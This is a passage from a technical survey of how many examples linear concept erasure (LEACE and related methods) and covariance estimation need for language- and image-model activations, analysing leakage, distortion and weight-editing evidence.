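With 8,192 examples, the sample variance along any direction chosen in advance is accurate, with a standard deviation of √(2/n), or 1.6% of the true value. The errors are much larger along the eigenvectors of Σ̂ because those directions depend on the sample. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, and in 4,096 dimensions the sample variance along it is nearly three times the true variance. Along the bottom eigenvector, the sample variance is less than a tenth of the true variance. Large eigenvalues therefore come out too large and small ones too small, while their average stays close to 1.

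The interval is 4√γ wide, so halving the width takes four times as many examples. Even with 100 examples per dimension, the extreme eigenvalues are off by about 20%.

### Why inversion is the weak point

Inverting the matrix magnifies the errors at the small end. At n = 8,192, the largest sample eigenvalue is 2.91 and its inverse is 0.34, when the correct value is 1. The smallest is 0.086, and its inverse is 11.7. The overestimates can't offset errors of that size, so the average inverse eigenvalue is too large by a factor of

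1/(1 − γ).

The factor above is a special case of a formula in Vastola and Rajan (2026), *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, for the average of 1/(λ + κ), where κ is a small number added to every eigenvalue λ to keep the inverse finite. When γ is below 1, the average approaches that factor as κ goes to zero. When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero, so the average grows without limit, roughly as (1 − 1/γ)/κ.

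The same factor applies to every true covariance, as long as the activations are Gaussian. We can write such activations as Σ^(1/2)z, where z has the identity as its covariance. Then

Σ̂⁻¹ = Σ^(−1/2) M⁻¹ Σ^(−1/2),

where M is the sample covariance of the z's. On average M⁻¹ is the identity divided by 1 − γ, so on average Σ̂⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹ divided by 1 − γ. How the variance is distributed over directions makes no difference.

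If this were the whole problem, it would be harmless. LEACE has the reading direction both above and below the fraction line, so a constant factor cancels. The damage comes from the scatter around the average, because any particular Σ̂⁻¹ is far too large in some directions and too small in others. To measure this, suppose that δ is known exactly and only Σ is estimated. Within a class, how closely do the scores of new activations along Σ̂⁻¹δ match their scores along the true Σ⁻¹δ? For Gaussian activations and large d and n, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

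√(1 − γ).

If we rescale the activations so that their true covariance is the identity, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between a fixed vector and M⁻¹ times that vector. The squared correlation is the square of the average of 1/λ, divided by the average of 1/λ². Vastola and Rajan's formulas give 1/(1 − γ) for the average of 1/λ and 1/(1 − γ)³ for the average of 1/λ², so the squared correlation is 1 − γ.

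Reaching a correlation of c therefore takes d/(1 − c²) examples, which is about 10d for 0.95 and 50d for 0.99. With d = 4,096, that is about 42,000 and 206,000 examples. The formula for the mean difference is nearly the same, but it uses the noise ratio ρ, which was between 3 and 24, instead of d.

With fewer than d examples, many users fall back on the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest. Vastola and Rajan study a linear diffusion model, a simple model similar to an image generator, whose ideal weights are the negative inverse covariance of its data. Let γ be d divided by the number of examples. The error caused by noise in the training target is proportional to γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1 and to 1/(γ − 1) when it is above. At d = 4,096, this factor is 10.1 for 4,500 examples but only 0.3 for 1,000. The fit on 1,000 examples is not better overall, because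 it ignores three quarters of the dimensions. But a user who goes from 1,000 examples to 4,500 may well see a pseudo-inverse estimate get noisier.

Investors face the same problem when they look for the portfolio with the lowest variance. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times a vector of ones, which is the Fisher formula with that vector in place of δ. Rice tested such portfolios on daily returns of 49 US industries from 1990 to 2026. Portfolios built from the raw sample covariance showed the loss in performance that the theory predicts, and correcting the eigenvalues helped most when the estimation period was short.

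### What a low effective rank makes easier

If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the covariance matrix as a whole is much easier to estimate than these figures suggest. The usual measure of error for the whole matrix is the spectral norm ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖, the largest error in the variance along any direction of length one. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove that for Gaussian data its expected value is of the order of

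λ₁ · max(√(r/n), r/n),

where λ₁ is now the largest true eigenvalue and r is the effective rank, tr(Σ)/λ₁. (They define r slightly differently, but the two versions agree up to a constant factor.) They prove this both as an upper and as a lower bound, so no better rate is possible. Older bounds had d in place of r, or r multiplied by the logarithm of d.

The theorem leaves the constants open, which limits its use for choosing a sample size. Stojnic (2026), in *Precise sample covariance spectral norm error*, derives the exact limit for Gaussian data when n/d stays fixed. If Σ is the identity, the limit is 2√γ + γ, which is 0.73 for ten examples per dimension and 0.21 for a hundred. For other matrices the exact value requires solving an equation that involves all the eigenvalues, but a simpler upper bound follows from his argument. Relative to λ₁, the error is at most about

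2√(r/n) + r/n.

By this bound, about 51r examples keep the error within 30% of λ₁, and about 420r keep it within 10%.

An error that is small relative to λ₁ can still be much larger than the variance in most directions. Suppose a covariance matrix with d = 4,096 has a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all the others, which gives it an effective rank of 5.1. With 500 examples, the error is at most about 21% of λ₁, but this limit is 210 times the true variance in all but one direction. About 3,600 of the sample eigenvalues are zero, so the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. The low effective rank makes λ₁ easy to estimate but doesn't help with the inverse, which gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance.

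Single eigenvalues also differ greatly in difficulty. From an equation that Rice gives for eigenvalues outside the bulk, a true eigenvalue ℓ that lies well above the others appears in the sample near

ℓ · (1 + (1/n) Σⱼ λⱼ/(ℓ − λⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the other true eigenvalues. In the invented example the top eigenvalue comes out 0.8% too high on average, with a random error of about 6%. Five hundred examples are plenty for it. Whether the matching eigenvector points the right way is a separate question with its own conditions.

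### Measured spectra of activations

Language-model activations closely resemble the invented matrix. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten open models on Wikipedia text. In each model, a single direction held most of the variance, from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it lies between 1.0 and 1.4 in all ten.

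The dominant direction comes from a small number of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Surplus attention from other tokens goes to these positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one vector with massive activations, if long enough, makes a single direction dominate however the other tokens' vectors are arranged. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

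*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar divide between models. In models with massive activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single values reach about 8,000, one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In others, including Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions at every depth. Llama models appear on both sides of the divide, probably because the studies recorded activations at different token positions. Activations recorded at the last token of a statement rarely include the first position, so the figures that exclude it are the relevant ones for most labelled data.

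Massive activations also make the sample-size bound unreliable, because it assumes Gaussian data, or at least data without heavy tails. Suppose that one token in 500 is massive and that these tokens account for nearly all the variance. A random sample of 1,000 tokens then contains two of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is typically off by about 70%. The bound would give an error of only about 6%, because the effective rank is close to 1.

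Once the outliers are removed, the variance is spread over many more directions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, dropped activations of extreme length and computed spectra from 10 million tokens. They report an effective rank of 3,611 out of 4,096 for the residual stream in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 2,500 for the outputs of the attention layers. The residual stream is the running activation to which each layer adds its output, and steering and erasure usually act on it.

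These figures use a different definition from the others, which is why the two sets seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues take the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, which measures how evenly the standard deviations are spread. The ratio tr(Σ)/λ₁ divides the total variance by the largest eigenvalue. With the first position excluded, Delisle and Tan's 3% implies a ratio of at most about 33 for the same model.

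A single spectrum can have both properties. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−0.75) and d = 4,096, then tr(Σ)/λ₁ is about 29 and the entropy version is about 3,630. This calculation shows only that the measurements are compatible, and it is not a fit to the model's actual spectrum. A power law is plausible, though. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectra inside feed-forward layers this way, and *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from the power law in word frequencies. The value of tr(Σ)/λ₁ depends heavily on the decay exponent. If the exponent is above 1, the ratio approaches a fixed number as d grows, for example 1.6 for an exponent of 2.

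*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that a closely related ratio is low for the queries, keys and values in all attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That ratio is computed without subtracting the mean activation, so a large mean would lower it even if the variation around the mean were spread widely.

For the power-law example, the bound above gives about 1,500 examples for an error of at most 30% of λ₁, and 12,000 for at most 10%. With 1,000 examples, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue is about 3% too high. None of this helps with estimating the inverse, which still takes about 42,000 examples to reach a correlation of 0.95.

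Wang and colleagues provide evidence against discarding the residual stream's low-variance directions and inverting only the rest, which would otherwise help. All of the residual stream's singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, so there is no obvious cutoff. The model also evidently uses the low-variance directions. When they replaced activations with their projection onto the leading directions, recovering 99% of the model's predictive ability took 96.9% of the dimensions in the residual stream, compared with 39.1% in attention outputs.

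Delisle and Tan found that a single dominant direction can also distort evaluations of sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a small number of learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Similarly, a covariance estimate can have a small error in spectral norm and still be inaccurate outside the dominant direction.

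All these spectra describe activations on general text, so they correspond to the total covariance S. The within-class covariance of a labelled dataset can have a different spectrum, especially if all its examples share a template and a token position.

### How many independent examples a document contains

The formulas above count independent examples. A single long document supplies thousands of tokens, but they aren't independent because they share a topic, an author and a style, so tens of thousands of activations are easier to collect than that many independent examples. Wang and colleagues note that activations at different positions in a document are often highly correlated, so they shuffle their training data across documents. Shuffling helps with training in batches but doesn't add independent examples.

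A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each document contributes m tokens, and that along some direction any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of τ. For estimating a mean along that direction, n tokens are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)τ)

independent ones. For estimating a variance, what counts is the correlation between squared values, which for Gaussian activations is τ², so τ² replaces τ in the formula.

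With τ = 0.1, 100 documents of 500 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens in total, are equivalent to about 980 independent tokens for estimating a mean and 8,300 for estimating a variance. With τ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 330 and 1,090. Longer documents hardly help. Even with unlimited tokens per document, 100 documents with τ = 0.1 are equivalent to at most 1,000 independent tokens for a mean and 10,000 for a variance.

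Users can estimate n_eff for a mean without knowing τ. It equals the number of documents times the variance of single tokens divided by the variance of document averages. If document averages have a tenth of the variance of single tokens, each document counts as ten independent tokens. n_eff depends on the direction and is likely to be lowest for directions related to topic or style, which barely change within a document. If a label applies to a whole passage, as with toxicity, all the passage's tokens share it, so the number of passages is the safer count for δ.

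Dependence among tokens is easy to overlook because it may cause no error when the covariance matrix is inverted. Fifty thousand correlated tokens can still vary in all 4,096 dimensions, which makes the matrix invertible.

### How many vectors weight editing needs

The best practical evidence on this question comes from a neighbouring field. Weight-editing methods change a fact stored in a model, such as the capital of a country, by altering a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. ROME edits one fact at a time, EMMET extends it to batches, and MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits thousands together. All three have closed-form solutions. MEMIT's change to the weights is

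(V − W₀K) Kᵀ (λC₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

W₀ is the original weight matrix, K holds the input vectors ("keys") for the facts to change, V holds the desired outputs, and λ here is a weighting factor. C₀ is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k from ordinary text, which is their covariance matrix without the mean subtracted, multiplied by the number of keys. As in LEACE, the inverse steers the edit away from directions in which ordinary activations vary strongly, to minimize the effect on unrelated text.

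Computing C₀ requires no labels, so MEMIT could use a large sample, which for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 44 million vectors per layer and 36 hours on one GPU, and examines how few vectors are enough. The minimum depends on the length of a key, d_k, which is usually four times the width of the residual stream and is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. A single edit needs at least d_k − 1 independent keys for the inverse to exist.

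They tested multiples of d_k on a standard set of counterfactual edits. The score combines how often the edit succeeds, how often it carries over to paraphrases, and how often neighbouring facts stay unchanged. The table lists this score for single edits with EMMET.

| Keys used for C₀ | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × d_k | 49.9 | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| 2 × d_k | 82.6 | 87.7 | 74.4 |
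| 3 × d_k | 83.3 | 89.2 | 76.3 |
| 4 × d_k | 83.3 | 89.0 | 77.7 |
| 10 × d_k | 83.9 | 89.5 | 79.3 |
| about 44 million | 83.6 | 89.7 | 80.8 |

With n equal to d_k, the method fails completely. Each component of the score measures which of two answers the model prefers, so a score of 50 is about chance. This matches the theory near γ = 1, where the smallest eigenvalues are almost zero. Twice d_k is nearly enough for the two GPT models. Llama 2 needs more, particularly with MEMIT, where single edits scored 65.0 at 2 × d_k and 79.0 with the full set. For small batches on Llama 2, the matrix sometimes had no inverse even though there were more keys than dimensions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to strongly correlated keys and fixed it with a small regularisation term. They recommend 10 × d_k in general, which is less than 0.4% of the original number.

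However, the combined score obscures damage to neighbouring facts. For single MEMIT edits on GPT-J, every edit succeeded with 2 × d_k keys, but only 68% of neighbouring facts stayed intact, compared with 80% with the full set. With 10 × d_k keys, the share was still only 75%. The difference mostly disappeared with batches of 16 or more edits. An evaluation that checked only whether the edits succeeded would therefore miss the damage caused by a poor covariance estimate. Gupta and colleagues did not test how the number of keys affects the model's general performance.

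The correlation formula also reaches 0.95 at ten examples per dimension. The agreement is partly luck, because the keys are neither Gaussian nor independent, but it suggests that the formula gives the right order of magnitude. An eraser that acts on a residual stream with d = 4,096 would need about 41,000 activations to reach the same ratio. The 50,000 unlabelled activations that Gaintseva and colleagues used for the total covariance would be enough, if tokens from the same text aren't too similar in content. The LEACE experiments on LLaMA 7B used 4.2 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as this ratio requires. A set of 1,000 labelled examples provides only about one example for every four dimensions, so a user who estimates the covariance from that set alone has to regularise it heavily or use a method that doesn't need its inverse.

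## How much does an eraser fitted on a finite sample leak and distort?

An eraser computed from a sample of any size removes the concept completely from that sample, but only partly from new activations. Error in the estimated mean difference δ̂ leaves part of the concept in new activations (leakage), while error in the estimated covariance Σ̂ makes the edit larger than necessary (distortion). Eliminating leakage takes far more data than eliminating distortion. With d = 4,096 and ten examples per dimension, the edit is nearly as small as it can be, but a good linear classifier can still find clear traces of the concept.

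### Why erasure always succeeds on the fitting sample

All the erasers for two-valued concepts described so far that don't need the label have the form

x → x − P̂(x − μ̂), with P̂ = δ̂v̂ᵀ/(v̂ᵀδ̂) and v̂ = Aδ̂.

For LEACE, A is Σ̂⁻¹. For orthogonal projection, it is the identity matrix. On the fitting sample, δ̂ is the actual difference between the class means, so it cancels just as the true δ did earlier:

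(I − P̂)δ̂ = δ̂ − δ̂ · (v̂ᵀδ̂)/(v̂ᵀδ̂) = 0.

This holds for every positive-definite A, because then v̂ᵀδ̂ = δ̂ᵀAδ̂ can't be zero. An eraser with a badly wrong covariance matrix therefore passes the test on the data it was fitted on just as well as one with the right matrix.

New activations have the true mean difference, δ = δ̂ − e, where e is the estimation error. After erasure, what remains of it is

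(I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)e.

The choice of A affects which vector remains but not how well the best linear classifier can use it. Up to a constant, every linear score of the erased activations equals a score wᵀx of the original ones with w perpendicular to δ̂, and every such w is available whichever A the eraser uses. The leakage to the best linear classifier therefore depends only on δ̂.

In the eight-example case from the beginning, δ = (4, 0) and D = 4. Suppose a sample gives δ̂ = (4, 1), which is 14° off. If the eraser uses the true Σ, as LEACE would, the remaining mean difference is (−0.8, −1.2). With orthogonal projection it is about (0.24, −0.94). After either edit, the classes are still 1.26 standard deviations apart along (1, −4), the only direction perpendicular to δ̂. This is almost a third of the original separation of four standard deviations.

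Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same direction, linear models retrained on their outputs without a regularisation penalty make identical predictions. With a penalty, or without retraining, the predictions generally differ.

### How much of the concept remains

To calculate the leakage, assume that both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and rescale the activations so that Σ becomes the identity. The true mean difference then has length D. The estimate is off by a vector whose expected squared length is

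e² = 4d/n

for balanced classes, as derived earlier. In thousands of dimensions this vector is nearly perpendicular to the true mean difference. The best classifier has to work perpendicular to δ̂, so it keeps only the part of the true difference that lies outside the estimated direction. Its squared discriminability is D² times the squared sine of the angle between the two, which is

D²e²/(D² + e²).

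With little data, e² is much larger than D² and the result is close to D², so the eraser removes almost nothing. With plenty of data, the result is close to e² = 4d/n, however strong the concept was. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this second case.

The table uses d = 4,096 and D = 3. It measures leakage by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. For Gaussian classes, AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives 0.983 before erasure, compared with 0.5 for chance. All entries are calculated under the model, not measured.

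| Examples used to fit the eraser | e² | AUROC of the best linear classifier | AUROC of a classifier trained on 1,000 erased examples | Growth of the within-class part of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.3 (equal variances only) |
| 4,500 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 11.1 |
| 8,192 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 40,960 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.11 |
| 409,600 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

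An eraser fitted on 1,000 examples barely lowers the AUROC of the best classifier. Lowering it to 0.55 takes about 126 examples per dimension, or more than 500,000 in total.

These numbers are consistent with the earlier finding that a few hundred examples give an accurate mean difference, because that finding was about the angle between δ̂ and δ, to which low-variance directions add almost nothing. A linear classifier can still use those directions by multiplying a tiny coordinate by a large weight. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another has 0.01, the error in δ̂ is 10,000 times as large along the first, but in both cases it is 2/√n standard deviations and adds 4/n to e². Every direction counts equally, so e² depends on the full d rather than the effective rank. A classifier that used only the k directions with the most variance would find much less, roughly 4k/n instead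 of 4d/n when the concept is strong.

The best classifier is also an idealised opponent, since it knows the erased distributions exactly. A real attacker, meaning anyone who tries to recover the concept from erased activations, has to find the remaining difference from labelled examples and runs into the same estimation problem. Write R² for the squared discriminability that is left. If the attacker knows the covariance and estimates the mean difference from m new examples, the resulting classifier has a discriminability of

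R²/√(R² + 4d/m).

The fourth column of the table is for an attacker with m = 1,000 examples. After an eraser fitted on 40,960 examples, this attacker scores only 0.53, although 0.67 is possible. An attacker who must also estimate the covariance from the 1,000 examples will usually do even worse. A low score on a small test set therefore reflects the size of the test set more than the quality of the eraser.

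The formula also implies that extra unlabelled activations don't reduce leakage, since they improve only Σ̂. The 50,000 that Gaintseva and colleagues used therefore reduced only distortion. Matched pairs can help a great deal. If the two activations in a pair had a within-class correlation of 0.9 in every direction, e² would be a tenth as large for the same number of examples. Tokens from the same document help less than independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1 in every direction, the 50,000 tokens from 100 documents in the earlier example would be equivalent to about 980 independent tokens for estimating a mean, so the first row of the table would apply.

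The choice of A does matter for a model that reads the erased activations without retraining. The eraser subtracts δ̂ times v̂ᵀδ/(v̂ᵀδ̂) from the true mean difference. For LEACE, even with the true Σ, this multiplier is about D²/(D² + e²), which is 0.35 in the first row, so the remaining mean difference is about 65% as long as δ. Orthogonal projection does better if the estimate is accurate in Euclidean distance. With 500 examples per class and ρ = 24, the noisiest case considered earlier, it leaves a mean difference about 21% as long as δ. This comparison follows from the formulas, and none of the studies discussed here has tested it. It suggests that with few examples, LEACE may leave more of the concept available to the model's later layers than orthogonal projection does, even though a retrained linear classifier would recover the same amount after either.

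### Held-out leakage in image models

He and colleagues measured the gap between the fitting sample and new data. They erased facial attributes, such as smiling, from the 768-dimensional outputs of four image models on a public collection of celebrity photographs. In each of 85 attribute pairs, one attribute was the information to hide and the other was the task the data should still support. No person appeared in more than one of the sets used for fitting the eraser, training the attacker and testing.

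A linear classifier trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data scored exactly 0.5 in every case, as the proof requires. On new people, a linear classifier averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903, because nonlinear classifiers can still detect a concept when the class means are equal.

The experiment's splits leave about 93,000 images for fitting each eraser, or 121 per dimension. At that ratio, the formula gives at most 0.55 for an attribute that half the images show. For uneven classes, e² is d/(np(1−p)), where p is the share of images with the attribute, and the limit rises to 0.62 when that share is 5%. The experiment's attacker, with about 23,000 training images, should reach between 0.52 and 0.55 for shares from 5% to 50%. The measured averages lie in the upper part of that 0.52 to 0.55 range, probably in part because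 photographs of the same person aren't independent, which makes the effective sample smaller than 93,000. Attributes also needn't be Gaussian with equal covariances.

This leakage is weak, but getting it this low took more than a hundred images per dimension. *LEACE* used separate sets of 4.2 million tokens to fit and evaluate its erasers on LLaMA 7B, where d = 4,096. If those tokens were independent, the best linear classifier for a balanced two-valued concept would score about 0.52. These experiments erased the concept at every layer and fitted each eraser to activations that the previous erasers had cleaned. The earlier erasers remove less of the concept from new text, so the later erasers' inputs contain traces of it that were absent from their fitting data.

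### How much larger the edit becomes

An eraser subtracts some fraction of δ̂ from each activation. Part of the average squared edit comes from bringing the class averages together, which erasure requires. The rest comes from variation within each class, since examples with the same label score differently along the reading direction. In the eight-example case, these parts contribute 4 and 1 to LEACE's average of 5. Only the within-class part depends on how well v̂ is chosen.

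For a given δ̂, the smallest within-class part comes from the v that

minimises vᵀΣv subject to vᵀδ̂ = 1.

The lowest-variance portfolio from the previous section solves the same problem, with a vector of ones in place of δ̂. Bodnar, Parolya and Schmid (2014), in *Estimation of the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio in High Dimensions*, prove that using the sample covariance multiplies the variance of this portfolio on new data by 1/(1 − γ) when γ = d/n is below 1. For erasure, the within-class part of the edit therefore grows by a factor of

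n/(n − d).

The factor is the inverse of the squared correlation between estimated and true scores derived in the previous section. For Gaussian data, the sample means are independent of the sample covariance, so δ̂ can replace the fixed vector of ones in the portfolio theorem. The theorem doesn't require Gaussian returns. It requires slightly more than four finite moments and sets no limit on the largest eigenvalue, which is useful for activations whose variance lies mostly in one direction. In simulations with normal returns, the excess variance approached the predicted values of about 11% at γ = 0.1 and 100% at γ = 0.5.

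At d = 4,096, the factor is 11 for 4,500 examples and 2 for 8,192. The whole edit grows by less than this factor because the movement of the class averages doesn't change. If δ is known and D = 3, the average squared edit is 4.1 times the minimum at 4,500 examples, 1.31 times at 8,192 and 1.03 times at 40,960. Error in δ̂ adds some further distortion because it lengthens the removed vector and tilts it toward unrelated features.

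Orthogonal projection needs no covariance, so this inflation doesn't affect it, but its reading direction isn't optimal. Its within-class part exceeds the minimum by the factor

K = (δᵀΣδ)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/‖δ‖⁴.

LEACE with a sample covariance makes the smaller edit only if n is above dK/(K − 1). In the eight-example case K is 2, so LEACE would need more than two examples per dimension to make the smaller edit. If K is 10, which is plausible when variances differ greatly between directions, the threshold is about 1.1 examples per dimension. Shrinking the covariance estimate should lower this threshold.

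Holstege and colleagues provide evidence that the reading direction matters for a model that isn't retrained. They gave Llama models sentences about people in various professions and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for stereotypical associations with men ("plumber" scores high) and another for factual associations ("waiter" scores high, "waitress" low). They erased the stereotype score from the last layer and measured how strongly each score still predicted the pronoun.

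In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE, and 5.9 after orthogonal projection. In Llama 3 8B, the multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 3.5 with orthogonal projection. Both methods reduced the effect of the stereotype score about equally, so they differed mainly in how much they damaged the factual information that should have been preserved.

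### With fewer examples than dimensions

LEACE behaves differently when n is no larger than d. Its reading direction, computed from the total covariance, is the coefficient vector of a least-squares regression that predicts the label from the activation. With at most d + 1 examples in general position, this regression can fit every label exactly, so all training examples with the same label get the same score. When n is no larger than d, many coefficient vectors fit exactly, and the pseudo-inverse in LEACE gives the shortest.

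The amount LEACE subtracts from a training example therefore depends only on the example's label. In a balanced sample, it shifts every example with the concept by −δ̂/2 and every other example by +δ̂/2. This edit is usually called oracle LEACE, and EleutherAI derived it for users who know the label of every activation. Because the edit has no within-class part on the fitting sample, LEACE appears to achieve the smallest possible distortion there.

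New activations don't have such uniform scores. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions within a class, with d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and D = 3. The eraser then subtracts an average of 0.18δ̂ from new examples with the concept, compared with 0.5δ̂ in training. The fraction varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the eraser pushes about 22% of new examples in the wrong direction. An eraser that used the true means and covariance would push about 7% in the wrong direction.

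In this equal-variance case, the within-class part exceeds its minimum by a factor of d/(d − n) when n is below d, and n/(n − d) when it is above. Both factors become enormous as n approaches d:

- 2 at 2,048 examples
- 43 at 4,000
- 40 at 4,200
- 2 at 8,192

Doubling the sample from about 2,000 to 4,000 would make distortion more than twenty times worse. When n is just below d, the regression can still fit every label, but only with very large weights on directions that hardly vary in the sample. Leakage falls steadily as n grows instead of peaking, because δ̂ doesn't involve an inverse.

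The result depends on which matrix the user inverts. Using the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance discards the part of δ̂ that lies outside the sample's within-class variation, which is the part LEACE uses. For the equivalent portfolio, Bodnar and colleagues give a factor of γ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1. At 1,000 examples this factor is 5.4, compared with 1.3 for the total covariance.

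Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, study the regression itself, for a numerical outcome with noise. The error due to noise depends on γ as it did for the pseudo-inverse in the previous section, with the same peak near γ = 1. They also find that the error can vary greatly between samples. The probability that it exceeds a large value x falls only as x to the power −(|d − n| + 1)/2. When n equals d, the exponent is −1/2, and the probability falls so slowly that the average error is infinite. When n and d differ by a hundred, extreme errors are very rare. Adding a multiple of the identity to the covariance before inverting it suppresses these extreme errors at any n.

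According to *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (2019), a regression that fits its training labels exactly can still predict well on new data if a few eigenvalues dominate the covariance and the true coefficients lie mostly along the matching eigenvectors. Activations often meet the first condition. The second is less likely to hold for erasure, because the true coefficients are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which gives the dominant directions the least weight. The second condition would hold if the concept accounted for most of the variance, but in language models the dominant direction often comes from massive activations, which have little to do with any particular concept.

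The equivalence with oracle LEACE also creates a risk for anyone who trains a network on the erased fitting data. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE here, because a fixed function of the activation can't add information about the label. That argument assumes the function was chosen without the labels of the activations it edits. If a user fits LEACE on 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions and trains a network on those same examples, ordinary and oracle LEACE make identical edits, so the warning about oracle LEACE should apply.

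### Erasing within groups

Some applications need the concept to be undetectable within each of several groups, which leaves fewer examples for estimating each mean difference. He et al. study a hospital that shares an image model's outputs for chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because this reveals past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are strongly associated, with 1,253 of the 1,423 images that have a tube also showing a collapsed lung.

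Ordinary LEACE equalises the means of patients with and without a tube over the whole population. Because having a tube is associated with having a collapsed lung, this also removes much of the linear evidence for a collapsed lung, and the AUROC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, differences remain between those with and without a tube. He et al. prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no edit can equalise the means of the attribute's groups both overall and within each task label while keeping the means of the two task labels different.

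Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis. It computes one mean difference per diagnosis and removes both directions, using a covariance estimated from all patients. This raised the detector's AUROC to 0.865, but one of the two mean differences rests on very little data, because the fitting sample contained only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

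The table shows how well a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis detected the tube within each diagnosis, for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. In the first two rows, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one set of patients and applied it to others. In the last two, they included the images to be released in the fitting data.

| Eraser | Fitted on | AUROC without collapsed lung | AUROC with collapsed lung |
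|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| LEACE | the released images | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | the released images | 0.502 | 0.483 |

On new patients without a collapsed lung, the method designed to protect each group leaked more than ordinary LEACE. When its fitting data included the released images, the leakage disappeared, so nearly all of it came from estimation error. Ordinary LEACE still leaked in that case, because it doesn't try to equalise the means within a diagnosis.

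The true leakage in the small group is probably higher than 0.651, because, judging by the splits, the attacker had only about 25 images with a tube and no collapsed lung to learn from. For uneven classes, e² is d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which is about 7.9 for this group. If D were 3 within the group, the best linear classifier would score about 0.93. He and colleagues recommend having enough examples of every combination of task and attribute. Someone who releases a fixed set of labelled activations can also fit the eraser on that set, since the guarantee then covers the released data.

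Estimating a separate covariance for each group makes matters worse, because the size of each group then determines its distortion as well as its leakage. A group with fewer than 2d examples has at least twice the minimum within-class edit, except well below d. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) fits one LEACE eraser for each value of the task label. It refits them every five passes through the training data because the network that produces the activations is still learning and can move the private information into directions that an old eraser doesn't cover.

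### Protecting a second label

Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE, removes a concept while leaving the covariance between the activations and a task label unchanged. The user must estimate that covariance as well as everything LEACE requires. For a two-valued task, this means estimating a second mean difference, δ_y, between examples with and without the task label.

When the concept also has two values, SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE and differs only in its reading direction, which is the v with the smallest variance that satisfies both vᵀδ̂ = 1 and vᵀδ̂_y = 0. The second condition means that the edit leaves the estimated task difference unchanged. By the argument at the start of this section, an error in δ̂_y can't increase leakage to a retrained linear classifier. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for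 such classifiers. An error in δ̂_y does, however, make the edit shift the true task difference by some multiple of δ̂.

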